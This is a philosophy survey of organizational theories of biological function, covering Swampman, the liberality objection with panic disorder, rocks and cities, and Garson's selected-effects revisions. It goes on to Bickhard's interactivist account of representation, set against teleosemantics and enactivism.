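The organizational account isn't among Garson's main targets, though he lists McLaughlin's version with the historical theories. Conley's defence only partly works for the organizational account. Barandiaran bases his standard on what a body needs now, so he can keep history out of it, much as Conley keeps history out of Boorse's functions. But Mossio and his co-authors include the explanation of why a part is there in their definition of function. If that explanation depends on the past, they can't assign the history to some other concept.

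### Swampman's first hour

"Historical" can mean at least three things in this debate. A function may depend on *selection over generations*, in which earlier variants reproduced at different rates. It may depend on *the past of this individual*, such as whether this heart has already helped keep its owner alive. Or it may depend only on *the time a causal loop takes*. Such a loop cannot exist at a single instant, but some or all of it may lie in the future.

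The organizational account never requires selection, but it does require enough time for a loop to complete, and that time differs from part to part. Saborido and colleagues contrast the lungs, which a person can't do without for long, with the stomach, which can go unused for days. For sperm, the loop takes a generation. Theorists dispute whether the account also requires facts about the individual's past, and the answer depends on what they want a function to explain. If the function has to explain why the part is there *now*, some of the loop must already have happened.

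Newborn babies show that this requirement is too strict for individual bodies. A baby gets oxygen through the placenta before birth, so its lungs have not supplied any before its first breath. If only the baby's own past counted, its lungs would not yet have the function of supplying oxygen, so lungs that failed at the first breath would not be malfunctioning. A theorist could include the mother in the system, since her lungs have been supplying oxygen for years, or let the function depend on what the baby's lungs would do for it from now on.

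Swampman has no mother, so only the second option is open to him. At the instant when the lightning assembles him, his heart has not yet pumped anything, and it is there only because of the lightning. On the backward-looking reading, it has no function. If the actual future counts, it has one provided that he lives long enough, so a second bolt that killed him a moment later would mean that it never had a function. If it is enough that pumping would help to maintain the body that maintains the heart, the heart has its function immediately. Most people who believe in Swampman's functions want this last verdict, but it does not explain why the heart is there.

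The disagreement over Swampman's heart doesn't last long. An adult has about 5 litres of blood, and a resting heart pumps about 5 litres a minute, so within a few minutes his heart muscle is living on oxygen that its own beats have delivered. After an hour, the heart would be dead if it had not been beating, so it is still there because it pumps. All three readings now give it the function of pumping, even though it has no ancestors and no selection has taken place. On the selected-effects account, it still has no function. Garson, in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, goes further and holds that such a heart pumps blood but has no *mechanism* for pumping, because mechanisms require functions and functions require the right history. An organizational theorist can reply that the heart acquired all the history it needed in its first few minutes.

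If functions depended on past effects, other parts of Swampman would take longer to acquire theirs. His sperm could not have a function until he had a son who produced sperm of his own, and his clotting proteins would have none until he first cut himself. A surgeon who found before then that his blood could not clot would want to call this a defect. The organizational account allows this only if it counts what a part would do for the body as well as what it has already done.

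## The objection that too many things get functions

Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that organizational theories assign functions to things that have none. Philosophers call this the liberality objection. Swampman raises the opposite problem, for theories that deny functions to things that seem to have them.

His target is what he calls the basic organizational theory, which he takes to be common to every version. On this theory, a part T has the function of doing F if, by doing F, it helps that same T to persist or helps to multiply things of its kind. (He includes multiplication because a bee's sting does nothing for its own persistence.) Theorists disagree about whether the contribution must lie in the past, but he thinks the objection applies either way. His argument runs as follows:

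1. On the basic theory, anything that helps itself to persist by doing F has the function of doing F.
2. Some things help themselves to persist in this way but have no function.
3. So organizational theorists need an extra condition.
4. Each condition they have proposed either lets in similar cases or relies on a notion of value that does not belong in a naturalistic theory.
5. So we should reject the organizational theory of function.

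For the second premise, Garson borrows two examples from Boorse: a leaking hose that knocks out anyone who tries to mend it, and obesity, which tends to make people less active and so keeps them obese. Obesity therefore helps to explain its own persistence, but nobody thinks its function is to make people inactive. Selected-effects theorists can exclude it because selection never favoured obesity for having this effect. Organizational theorists don't want to appeal to selection, so they have to add some other condition, and Garson calls their theories "persistence-plus".

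The objection depends mainly on its fourth premise. Few organizational theorists hold the basic theory without adding conditions to it, and even if the conditions proposed so far fail, another might succeed.

### Panic disorder

Schlosser also requires complexity, meaning that a system can bring about its own recurrence by different routes in different circumstances. Garson illustrates this with the mimic octopus, which protects itself by imitating a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake, depending on the situation. A leaking hose fails the condition because it can only go on leaking. A moth's camouflage meets it, though it looks as simple as the leak, because a moth that escapes being eaten goes on to feed and mate in many ways, so its camouflage can recur by many routes.

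Garson argues that panic disorder is complex in this sense too. He relies on David Clark, a cognitive behavioural therapist who proposed in the 1980s that panic attacks begin when people misinterpret bodily sensations. For example, someone feels slightly lightheaded in a yoga posture and takes this for the start of a heart attack. She becomes frightened and looks out for more symptoms, notices some, and becomes more frightened.

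One attack then makes others more likely, in at least two ways. She worries about having another, so she pays closer attention to odd sensations and finds more of them to misread. She also avoids the posture, so she never learns that it is harmless. The disorder thus keeps itself going, but nobody thinks that panic attacks have the function of making people watchful. Psychologists and psychiatrists almost always describe the disorder as involving a dysfunction.

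The same example counts against organizational differentiation, the condition that Mossio and colleagues use to exclude flames. That condition probably also excludes obesity, since fat is the only structure in the loop. But what Garson calls the "panic system" has parts that contribute in different ways. Watchfulness leads to misread sensations, false beliefs lead to avoidance, and the attacks strengthen both. These descriptions are psychological, but some mechanism in the brain presumably underlies each of them.

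An organizational theorist could accept that these parts have functions. Watchfulness might have a function for the disorder while being a dysfunction for the patient, like the parasite's heart in Bickhard's example. Garson takes this reply seriously because he thinks parts of tumours have functions. Resistance to immune therapy, for example, has a function for the tumour, though not for the patient. But cancer cells vary and compete, so a tumour can evolve new defences against a treatment, and he knows of nothing similar in panic disorder. He argues that self-maintenance is the wrong kind of evidence for functions, but leaves open whether the parts of panic disorder could have them.

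Here he relies on selection to separate tumours from panic disorder, and an organizational theorist has no reason to accept that. How clinicians talk doesn't settle the matter either, because a disorder can be bad for the patient whether or not its parts do something for the disorder. A better reason to side with him is that the reply implies a very odd description of recovery. If avoidance has a function in the panic system, then when therapy succeeds and the patient goes back to yoga, something in her has stopped performing its function.

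### Must the system make its own parts?

A more promising condition is that the process must help make or repair its own parts. Rider, in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, takes it from work by Mossio and Moreno, who imagine billiard balls that bounce off one another forever on a frictionless table. Each collision helps cause later ones, but the collisions do nothing to make or repair the balls, so Mossio and Moreno call the motion a cycle but deny that it has closure.

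This condition excludes the hose, because the gas stops people from mending the break but does not produce it. Organizational theorists also have good reason to adopt the condition, because they want a function to explain why the part is there.

Rider concludes that panic disorder is also a mere cycle, but this is less clear. Although the body, rather than the disorder, makes the patient's brain cells, her attacks presumably change the connections between those cells, and these connections make her watchful. That seems enough for what Montévil and Mossio call dependence.

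They could require that a system build its parts from raw materials, but this would exclude viruses, which rely on the host cell to build their proteins. Garson reasonably assumes that parts of viruses can have functions. One could reply that a virus's genes determine the makeup of its proteins, whereas an attack only adjusts connections that already exist. This difference is real but a matter of degree, and the theory does not specify how much of a part the system has to determine.

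### Restricting the theory to living things

The simplest solution would be to count only contributions to the survival or reproduction of an organism. Panic disorder rarely helps anyone survive, so its parts would have no functions, and the hose and obesity would no longer be counterexamples. Garson replies that this defeats the purpose of the theory, which was to explain in general terms what a system is, without relying on biological details. Saborido and colleagues allow that parts of ecosystems can have functions. Mossio and colleagues describe living things as only "the most typical example" of closed and differentiated systems, which allows for non-living ones.

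It is also hard to say what "living" would add. If it means "organizationally closed", the restriction changes nothing. If it means something else, such as being made of cells or having evolved, the theorist has to explain why functions depend on that feature.

Rider suggests a less arbitrary way to reach the same result, using Montévil and Mossio's rule that only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints counts as closed. If the panic system is part of the patient's body, as the heart and lungs are, its parts have functions only if they help to maintain the body.

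But the panic system doesn't belong to the body as the heart and lungs do, because nothing else in the body depends on it. If the panic system is closed, adding it to the body's constraints gives a set that divides into two closed sets, which the definition forbids. It would then count as a separate system that lives off the body, as a tapeworm does. The rule therefore doesn't exclude panic disorder, and the theorist has to go back to arguing that the disorder doesn't produce its own parts.

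For McLaughlin, a part has a function only if what it does benefits the system. He uses Mark Bedau's example of replicating clay crystals, which Bedau argued could undergo natural selection but would still have no functions, since nothing is good or bad for a crystal. Nothing is good or bad for a hose either. Garson objects that McLaughlin never explains what it means for a system to have a good, and he suspects that any careful explanation would appeal to values. Garson may be wrong about that, but McLaughlin still needs an explanation that separates panic disorder from tumours, whose parts do seem to have functions.

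### Species and cities

The loops in the hose and panic attack examples seem too small and trivial to support functions. Some critics worry instead that a system can be too large and loose to support them. Christensen and Bickhard count species and cities as self-maintaining systems, so on their account whatever helps a species or a city to continue serves a function for it.

The unplanned features of a city are a harder case than its sewers and fire stations, which people built for a purpose and which would have functions on almost any theory. Suppose a city would break down without its cleaners and bus drivers, and the only homes they can afford are damp, crumbling flats. The disrepair keeps rents low and so helps keep the city going. On this theory, the disrepair has a function, and a landlord who mended the roofs and raised the rents would be interfering with it.

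Species raise a similar problem. Reproduction maintains a species, so on an organizational theory, having children serves a function for the species, and a person without children seems to be failing to perform that function.

Bickhard's distinction between serving a function and having one answers much of this objection. A childless person does not serve this function, but she would *have* it only if the rest of the species depended on her for it, and no large species depends on one member's offspring. Serving a function also does not make something good, because things serve functions only relative to a system. The crumbling flats may help the city to continue and still be a disgrace. The remaining difficulty is that this way of talking is unfamiliar, which is a smaller problem than a false claim about how cities work would be.

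Other organizational theorists are more cautious about such large systems. Montévil and Mossio allow a "tendency to closure", which comes in degrees. Rider describes how other philosophers have used this idea to assign functions to the organisms living together in a bromeliad, a tropical plant. The idea suits ecosystems and cities, whose parts depend on one another heavily in some places and hardly in others. But if closure comes in degrees, having a function presumably does too, and there may be no sharp answer to whether some part of a city has one.

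### A definition or a model

Rider thinks the search for better conditions is a mistake, because each new condition will lead to new counterexamples. He proposes treating closure of constraints as a general theoretical model rather than an analytic definition that has to fit every case of function and nothing else.

Rider draws on the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that a model cannot be fully general, realistic and precise at once, so scientists must give up some of one to gain more of the others. Closure of constraints is highly general. It describes no particular organism and makes no predictions until someone specifies which processes and constraints to study, and over what period. Rider compares closure to Carnot's ideal engine, which was a way to understand heat and work in real engines rather than a plan for a machine to be built.

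On this view, the test of the theory is whether it helps biologists. Rider's best example is a study of breast tissue by Montévil, the cancer researcher Ana Soto and their colleagues. They grew cells in a three-dimensional mesh of fibres and modelled how the cells constrain one another, both directly and by rearranging the fibres around them. Researchers can add or remove constraints in such a culture one at a time to see what each contributes. If closure guides experiments like this, it does not matter much that it may also fit panic disorder, because applying to unexpected cases does not in itself make a model bad.

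Rider defends closure well as a research tool, but concedes a lot about functions. Suppose the model fits a cell and a panic disorder equally well. Then fitting the model cannot be what gives the cell's parts their functions, and we need another reason to say that only the cell has functional parts. The breast-tissue researchers could also have done their study without the word "function", because they needed only the idea that constraints depend on one another. Garson suggests that the organizational theory may be valuable as a theory of something else, such as biological autonomy or individuality, so he could probably accept all of Rider's defence.

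Mossio and his co-authors hold that a system's organization settles what its parts are supposed to do, whether or not anyone finds it useful to model the system. They also use judgments about particular cases to support their conditions, as when they add differentiation to avoid attributing functions to flames. Garson points out that theorists who argue this way cannot object when he does the same. Treating the theory as a model would answer him only if Mossio and his co-authors also gave up the claim that it identifies which things have functions.

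### Rocks on a beach

Other theories of function, including the one Garson prefers, also have trouble with liberality. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson drops the requirement that things with functions descend from copies. On his theory, a part has the function of doing F if doing F caused it to reproduce more than its rivals in a population, or simply to outlast them. He wants the theory to cover brain cells, which don't produce offspring but may survive because of what they do.

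The standard counterexample is a beach covered with rocks. Waves wear away the soft ones and leave the hard ones. The hard rocks last longer because they are hard, but resisting erosion is not the function of their hardness, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned.

Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, recounts how he tried to exclude the rocks. He first argued that the members of a population affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, whereas a rock on a beach erodes at the same rate regardless of the rocks around it. Neander replied that rocks in a pile grind against one another, and the harder ones wear down the softer. Garson then required the members to be densely connected. He thought this ruled out a pile, since each rock touches only its neighbours. In a row of ten rocks, for example, only 9 of the 45 possible pairs are in contact. But Roloff (2023),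 in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, observes that in a pile of three rocks every pair can be in contact, and Conley imagined a machine that shakes a container of rocks so hard that they all keep colliding.

Garson now accepts that dense connection is not enough to make a population. In his amended definition, a population consists of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects by using a common resource in ways that make it easier or harder for the others to use. Animals at a waterhole meet this condition, but rocks in a shaking machine don't, because they share no resource.

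*Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* objects to the words "of the same type", which Garson needs because different species also compete for food. It argues that either the restriction is arbitrary, or a principled version of it still lets competition between species create functions. The paper recommends counting only selection for some *service* that a part performs. Roloff had already asked which population a brain cell belongs to. An animal's brain cells die if it starves, so their survival also depends on its rivals for food, and on the rivals' brain cells. The new clause about resources doesn't obviously settle this, since all these cells ultimately live on the same food.

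Rivers seem to be a counterexample to the amended definition too. Suppose two streams drain the same hillside, and the steeper one cuts back into the slope until it captures the other's water and the other dries up. The streams are of the same type and draw on a common resource, and the steeper one lasts longer because it erodes the ground faster. On the amended definition, its steep course seems to have the function of eroding the hillside. Garson could deny that streams "use" water in the relevant sense, but he would then have to explain what using a resource involves.

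Requiring descent from copies does not avoid such problems. Garson mentions Bedau's clay crystals and a machine imagined by the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner that copies ball bearings. Smooth bearings fall more often into the gaps where copying takes place, so eventually most bearings are smooth. Smoothness has spread because of what it does, but few people would say that it has a function.

Garson's conclusion seems too quick given that rival theories have the same problem, though this doesn't make the organizational theory correct. In 2017 he recommended rejecting the organizational theory because its conditions give panic disorder a function, but when critics found counterexamples to his own theory, he revised it more than once. Organizational theorists can ask for the same chance to revise theirs. The requirement that a system produce its parts is no more ad hoc than the requirement that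 competitors share a resource, and both still need to be made precise.

Garson thinks that parts of ecosystems and some social institutions may also acquire functions, by outlasting their rivals. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, argue that his theory escapes some of the objections to applying selected effects in ecology. If finding functions in a city is a problem for the organizational theory, it is a problem for Garson's theory too.

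### Companies and machines

The objection does show that something can help itself persist without having a function. An organizational theorist also has to require that the system produce or repair its parts and that the parts contribute in different ways. These two conditions, which don't require the system to be alive, exclude the hose, the flame and probably obesity. Whether they exclude panic disorder is disputed.

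A company could therefore meet these conditions. It recruits and trains its staff and replaces its equipment, which it can afford because the sales team brings in orders and the accounts department collects the money. If the accounts department has a function because it helps maintain the company, the theorist cannot deny functions to a machine's parts just because the machine isn't alive. She has to look at what the machine does to maintain itself and how much of that work other things do, as Christensen and Bickhard did with the howling loudspeaker.

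If the theory is limited to organisms, no machine can have functional parts, however well it repairs itself. But that result follows from the choice of definition, so we learn nothing about machines from it. Anyone who applies the theory without this limit also has to decide where the system ends, because a machine that does nothing to maintain itself may still be part of a company that does.

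## Representation as anticipation of possible interactions

Bickhard's theory of representation, interactivism, starts from the problem that an agent has to select one of several possible actions, some of which won't work where it is. Bickhard (2016) gives an example in *Inter- and En- activism*: nobody can get a beer from the fridge in the middle of a forest. In his view, representation began with internal states that indicate which interactions are currently possible. An interaction is anything a system does whose course depends partly on its surroundings, such as swimming, grasping or looking.

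### From selecting to being wrong

Bickhard calls an internal state an indication if it makes an interaction available to whatever process selects what the system does next. Bickhard, in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, derives truth and content from indications in roughly these steps:

1. A system that maintains itself by changing what it does has to select among interactions.
2. An interaction helps to maintain the system under some conditions and not under others.
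3. An indication that the interaction is appropriate now therefore presupposes that suitable conditions hold.
4. Many of these conditions concern the system's surroundings, and they may or may not hold.
5. The indication is true if they hold and false if they don't, and the presupposed conditions are its content.

The norm in step 2 comes from self-maintenance. If nothing depended on where a bacterium swam, no surroundings would be right or wrong for swimming. "Presuppose" means the same here as in Bickhard's account of the heart, where the rest of the body presupposes a pump because it cannot succeed without one. But an interaction often needs something outside the body, so presupposing it can amount to representing something about the world.

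The simplest case involves no selection among options. Bickhard counts even the bacterium's automatic switching between swimming and tumbling as a minimal form of representation, because by continuing to swim, it treats its surroundings as a place where swimming helps.

Suppose somebody adds an artificial sweetener to the water, which affects the bacterium's receptors exactly as sugar does but gives it no energy. The bacterium swims towards the sweetener. Swimming that way helps to maintain the bacterium only if there is food ahead, so the swimming presupposes that there is food, which is false. Nothing in the bacterium is broken, but the swimming is still an error because the bacterium will starve if it carries on, regardless of what its ancestors ate.

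The bacterium cannot discover this, because its receptors keep registering a rise. A more complicated bacterium might also monitor its energy reserves and tumble whenever they fell while its receptors registered a rise. Because it would respond to the failure, it would have what Bickhard calls system-detectable error. Bickhard says in *Interactive Knowing* that the ordinary bacterium has a very limited form of this, since it can detect that it is swimming away from sugar.

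The sweetener also exposes an ambiguity in the theory. Bickhard sometimes describes an indication as false when the interaction would not help to maintain the system, and sometimes when the interaction would not go as anticipated. An interaction that fails in one way usually fails in the other too. But swimming towards the sweetener goes exactly as the bacterium is prepared for it to go, and yet does not help to maintain the bacterium. The indication is therefore false by the standard of maintenance, but it is false by the standard of anticipation only if the bacterium anticipates a gain in energy.

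### The frog's options

A frog might have two flies and a worm within reach while the shadow of a hawk passes overhead. It can flick its tongue in one of several directions or jump into the water, but not all at once. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard argues that such an animal must have indications of several possibilities and a way to select among them that takes account of its goals and internal state. Each indication is true or false whether or not the frog acts on it. If the frog jumps into the water, its indication that it could have eaten may still have been false.

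To set up these indications at the right times, the frog has to react differently to different surroundings. Suppose a process in its visual system can end in state A or state B. Some surroundings lead to A and others to B, but being in A gives the frog no description of the surroundings that lead to it. Bickhard calls this differentiation contact and distinguishes it from content. Content arises when A leads the frog to set up an indication that it can flick its tongue in a certain way and eat. For the frog to survive, the surroundings that lead to A must usually include a fly in the right position, but the frog doesn't have to represent this fact.

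Contact can involve acting as well as sensing. In 1973, Bickhard modelled it with two abstract machines, one for the system and one for its environment, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs. The system reaches a given final state only after certain sequences of inputs, and only some environments would produce those sequences in response to its outputs. The final state therefore distinguishes environments by how they respond to the system, much as squeezing fruit distinguishes ripe from unripe. An eye that only takes in light is the limiting case. Textbooks say that some nerve cells "encode" lines or sound frequencies. Bickhard accepts that the cells respond selectively to these things but denies that they represent them by doing so.

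### Toy blocks and the number three

An indication that eating is possible is much simpler than a representation of an object. To explain how animals represent objects, Bickhard relies on the ways indications can be linked. An animal can have several indications at once, as the frog does. Indications are also conditional. Even when no flies are around, the frog is organized so that it would indicate eating if its visual process ended in A. And one interaction can make another possible, as opening the fridge makes it possible to take out a drink. In complex animals, these links form a large web, which the animal has to keep updating as it moves and its surroundings change.

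Bickhard adapts his account of objects from Piaget. A child with a toy block can look at the front, turn it over and look at the back, chew it or drop it. She can get from any of these interactions to any other, if necessary through others in between. This cluster of interactions survives many changes. If she leaves the block on the floor and goes into the next room, she can reach the whole cluster again by going back. If she put the block in the toy box, she has to open the box first. But if somebody burns or crushes the block, the cluster is gone. A child who keeps track of which changes preserve the cluster can represent a block that she cannot see.

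This is a plausible account of what it takes to treat something as a lasting object, but it doesn't explain how the child can represent this particular block. If a parent secretly replaced it with an identical one, all the same interactions would be available.

Numbers seem harder to explain this way, since nobody can physically manipulate the number three. Bickhard imagines a system that tries any method three times before trying something else. The system's own activity is then an instance of three. It can't represent this by interacting with its environment, but a second system that interacted with the first could distinguish processes that stop after three attempts from those that stop after two or four. A third system could represent properties of the second, and so on. This shows how a system could represent something abstract through interaction. It is only the beginning of a theory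 of arithmetic, which also has to account for numbers that no process has ever counted to.

### The argument against encodingism

Most theories of representation begin with a correspondence between an inner state and something in the world. The state might be caused by the thing, vary reliably with it or share its structure. "Encodingism" is Bickhard's term for the assumption that all representation is basically of this kind.

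Bickhard accepts that codes exist. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter "s", which is useful because dots are easier to send along a wire. But the code works only for people who can already represent the dots, the letter and the relation between them. He makes the same point about a correspondence that does not depend on convention. A detector in a mine counts neutrinos, particles produced by fusion in the sun, and the count varies with what is happening there. Physicists can learn about fusion from the count because they already know about neutrinos and the sun. An encoding thus gets its content from other representations. If those were encodings too, they would need to get their content from still others, and the regress would never end.

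There are also far too many correspondences. When somebody looks at a table, her brain activity is causally connected to her retinas, the light, the table's surface, the tree that supplied the wood and the sunlight that fed the tree. Something more than correspondence has to make one of these the thing she sees.

Shared structure has a similar problem. In a theory later than his account of functions, Cummins gives the example of a toy car steered by a card. A peg in the car follows a groove in the card, and if the groove has the same shape as a maze, the car gets through the maze. Bickhard replies that the card has that structure only relative to a peg. A car that responded to magnetic changes along the groove would be steered by a different structure in the same card. The card's shape and its match with the maze also don't determine the aim, since the same card would be the wrong one if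 the aim were to hit a particular wall.

Bickhard considers error the most serious problem for correspondence accounts of representation. If representation were only correspondence, a representation could not exist and still be false, so the "cat" state could not be wrong when a fox sets it off. He argues that a theory must also allow for animals sometimes detecting their own mistakes, since they learn from them.

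According to an old sceptical argument, nobody can find out whether their representations are true, because they would have to compare them with the world, and their only access to the world is through more representations. Bickhard thinks the argument would be unanswerable if representations were correspondences. But a system can test an anticipation without representing the world a second time. The frog is prepared for its tongue flick to lead to eating, and if it doesn't eat, its internal processes fail to go as prepared.

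This only partly answers the sceptic. When an anticipation fails, the system can tell that something was wrong, but it may not be able to tell what (the fly might have moved, or the frog might have injured its tongue). An anticipation can also succeed when something is wrong, as in the sweetener example. Somebody who doubts that we can ever *confirm* our representations could accept all of this.

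### What informational theories and teleosemantics can answer

Informational theorists have tried to explain how a representation can be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor considers somebody who sees a horse on a dark night and takes it for a cow. On his theory, the mistake depends on the correct cases, but not the reverse. Horses would not trigger the "cow" state unless cows did, but cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Bickhard offers a counterexample from chemistry. A poison can act on a nerve cell by fitting a receptor for one of the body's own chemical messengers. The poison's effect depends on the messenger's in the way Fodor requires, yet the receptor doesn't represent anything falsely. Fodor could restrict his theory to states that are already representations, but he would then need another theory of what makes them representations.

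Fred Dretske instead argues that a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, and that it can fail to perform this function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his worry about bacteria that live in oxygen-free mud on the sea floor. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down, away from the oxygen that would kill them. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake, unless the magnets' function is only to carry information about the local magnetic field, which they do perfectly. On the interactivist account, it is a mistake by the standard of self-maintenance, because following the field helps these bacteria only where it leads away from oxygen.

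Dretske's own solution is that learning recruits an inner state to cause a movement because of what the state carries information about. Bickhard objects that this "because" cannot be causal, since the animal has no access to the correlation between its inner state and the world. This objection seems wrong. If a rat gets food by pressing a lever when a light is on, the correlation between light and food explains why pressing then is rewarded, and so why the habit forms. The rat needn't represent the correlation for it to have this effect.

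Teleosemanticists can also say which of the many correspondences determines what a state represents. Neander points out that a frog's visual system responds to light reflected from a small, dark, moving thing as a means of responding to the thing itself. Selection favoured the response to the light because it enabled the response to the thing, so the state represents the thing, not the light. Millikan can add that light does not feed a frog. Both answers rely on facts about the frog's ancestry, not on an observer's interpretation of its states.

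Bickhard's remaining complaint is that the frog has no access to these facts, and so has no access to its own content. Teleosemanticists can reply that the frog doesn't need this access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their theories of content, like Millikan's definition of function, usually concern the real nature of a thing and not what people know about it. A person can use a belief, and give it up when things go wrong, without knowing what makes it about the world.

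Teleosemantics is also compatible with error detection. Suppose a frog snaps at a pellet, receptors in its mouth detect no food, and the frog becomes less likely to snap at pellets. Selection could have produced this whole arrangement. The frog corrects its behaviour without comparing a historical content with the world, but Bickhard's frog makes no such comparison either, since it only registers that its own processes have not gone as anticipated. His claim that rival theories make learning from error impossible is therefore too strong.

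Bickhard does have a more modest advantage over Millikan. For Millikan, a state could have the same content even if the animal could not respond to its errors. Bickhard thinks the content depends partly on what the animal is prepared for, which the animal also checks when it acts, so the content itself helps explain how the animal learns.

### The pellet and Swampman

The theories disagree about particular cases:

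| Case | Millikan | Neander | Bickhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy frog snaps at a dark pellet | False, because there is no frog food | True, because something small, dark and moving is there | False, because the frog cannot flick its tongue and eat there |
| Swampman's first moment | No content | No content | Content from the start |
| Can the system detect its errors? | Possible, but not part of what gives a state its content | Possible, but not part of what gives a state its content | Yes, when an interaction does not go as the system anticipates |

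Bickhard's verdict on the pellet looks like Millikan's, but it depends on what "eating" covers. If the frog's preparation covers only swallowing, and the frog swallows the pellet, everything goes as anticipated. If the preparation also covers being fed, or if the standard is the frog's maintenance, the indication is false. Millikan avoids this uncertainty by asking what must be present for the prey-catching system to feed the frog as it did when selection favoured it.

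Both theories face the question of how much a representation's content includes. A fly that carries a fatal infection doesn't benefit a frog, and neither does a healthy fly with a hungry crow beside it. Critics have argued that Millikan's theory therefore implies that the frog represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. She replies that the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to anything that carries information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of producing states with such specific content. Bickhard accepts that content has no limit, because there is no end to the things that might prevent an interaction. On his view, the conditions that an indication presupposes are implicit, so the frog doesn't have to store an endless list of them, but this also makes the content of its state much less definite than "there's a fly".

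Swampman has content on Bickhard's theory because he has all of Davidson's indications. If he reaches for a door handle, his indication that he can open the door is true or false depending on whether the door is locked. He doesn't need any history for this, since it depends on how his body is organized now and on what would happen if he pulled. But when Swampman thinks of an old friend of Davidson's, the problem is the same as with the toy block. His web of indications would fit an exact double of the friend equally well, and he has never met either of them. This result counts against Bickhard's theory only if physical replicas can think about different things, as most teleosemanticists hold.

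Interactivism is also not the only theory on which Swampman can have a mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bence Nanay keeps Dretske's idea that a representation has the function of carrying information, but holds that a part has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman can represent things even if representation is not a kind of anticipation.

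### Flies, galaxies and lucky mistakes

Bickhard can say that the frog's indication "I can flick my tongue and eat" concerns its surroundings as well as its own actions, even though the content does not mention a fly. The interaction is possible only if the surroundings are suitable, which in practice usually means a fly is there. But a worm or a piece of meat on a string would also make them suitable. If the frog represents flies as distinct from these other things, its web has to contain different possible interactions for each. It may be right to conclude that frogs do not represent flies specifically, since it is doubtful whether they distinguish flies from other small prey. People can think about a fly without wanting to do anything to it, so in their case the web has to explain much more.

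Representations of distant things, such as a galaxy or the Roman Empire, are harder for this account to explain because nobody can handle or visit those things. Bickhard counts reading an X-ray or a sonar display as perception, so an astronomer's representation of a galaxy could involve indications of what she would see if she pointed various telescopes at it. This seems to leave something out, because two theories about the inside of a black hole could predict exactly the same observations and still differ in content. A defender could look for differences in how the theories connect with other ideas, but Bickhard's sketches of how we represent blocks and numbers do not show how such connections would give the theories the right contents.

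Bickhard's rivals have similar trouble. Neander limits her causal theory to sensory and perceptual states, partly because future events can't cause present thoughts about them. Bickhard's theory handles thoughts about the future easily, since it treats representation as anticipation of possible interactions.

A more basic worry is that anticipating something already means representing it. If the frog anticipates eating by picturing itself with a full mouth, Bickhard has explained representation by means of representation. He answers that anticipation is a kind of readiness. A person going downstairs in the dark tenses her leg for one more step, and is jolted when her foot meets the floor too soon. Her muscles were ready for something that didn't happen, but she need not have pictured the step. Readiness alone is not enough, since a set mousetrap is also ready to snap shut. Bickhard recognizes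 that anticipation is already a normative notion, and says that its norm comes from the function of guiding the selection of interactions. The mousetrap selects nothing, and its continued existence does not depend on catching mice. This reply avoids the circularity only if one accepts his account of function.

The last objection is that a representation can be useful without being true. A thirsty antelope's state may wrongly indicate that it can drink at a dried-up pool, and walking there may take it out of the path of a rockfall. The representation is still false, even though it helps keep the antelope alive.

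Paul Pietroski makes the same point against Millikan with a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some colour-blind creatures, the kimu, acquire a mutation that puts them in a new brain state when they see red. They enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red. If somebody planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join the crowd. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state represents the absence of snorf.

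Bickhard could judge indications by whether the interaction helps to maintain the system. His view would then have to be close to Millikan's, because climbing keeps a kimu alive only where there are no snorf. He could instead judge them by whether the interaction goes as anticipated. The state would then be about red, as Pietroski says, because a kimu that reaches the red flag finds what it was prepared for, even though it is then eaten.

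Bickhard should choose the second standard. It correctly counts the antelope as mistaken, because the antelope was prepared to drink and found no water, and it concerns something the system can check. He would then have to give self-maintenance a smaller role. It would no longer determine whether a particular indication is true, but it would explain why there is something wrong with a false one, because a system that uses its indications to select what to do can't last long if most of them are false. The bacterium that swims towards the sweetener would not be making a mistake unless it was also prepared to be fed.

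### Where enactivists part company

Enactivists also connect mind with self-maintenance. Their tradition grew out of Maturana and Varela's work on autopoiesis, and Bickhard says he shares its central insight, that cognition belongs to the nature of living systems. People sometimes classify his interactivism as a kind of enactivism, but he considers this historically wrong.

The two approaches describe self-maintenance differently. In 2007, Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo defined a system as autonomous if its processes depend on one another and would tend to run down outside the network they form. This is close to closure in Montévil and Mossio's sense. Bickhard objects that such definitions treat the environment only as something the network needs. In his view, a living system consists of interactions that maintain the conditions for its own existence, and its actions on its surroundings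 are part of what it is. He also doubts that self-maintenance always produces a distinct individual. When crabgrass spreads across a field by runners, some alive and some rotting, there may be no definite number of plants.

The main disagreement concerns representation, which many enactivists reject. Bickhard agrees with their criticisms of encodings but thinks they draw the wrong conclusion. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, for example, argued in 2013 against theories that explain representation by computation or information, and inferred that there are no mental representations. Bickhard replies that refuting some theories of a thing doesn't show that the thing doesn't exist. He adds that enactivists rely on processes that can go wrong. When two people make sense of a situation together, each draws on past experience, which may mislead them. He thinks this possibility of error gives the processes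 a truth value.

An enactivist could answer that failing isn't the same as being false. If a chair collapses under somebody, his sitting down has failed, but it doesn't follow that he represented the chair falsely. This answer works well against Bickhard's simplest case, the bacterium. We can explain everything it does by saying that rising sugar makes it swim, and that swimming helps it when there is food ahead. Saying that it also represents its surroundings as suitable adds little. Tyler Burge has similarly complained that standard teleosemantics counts too many things as representing.

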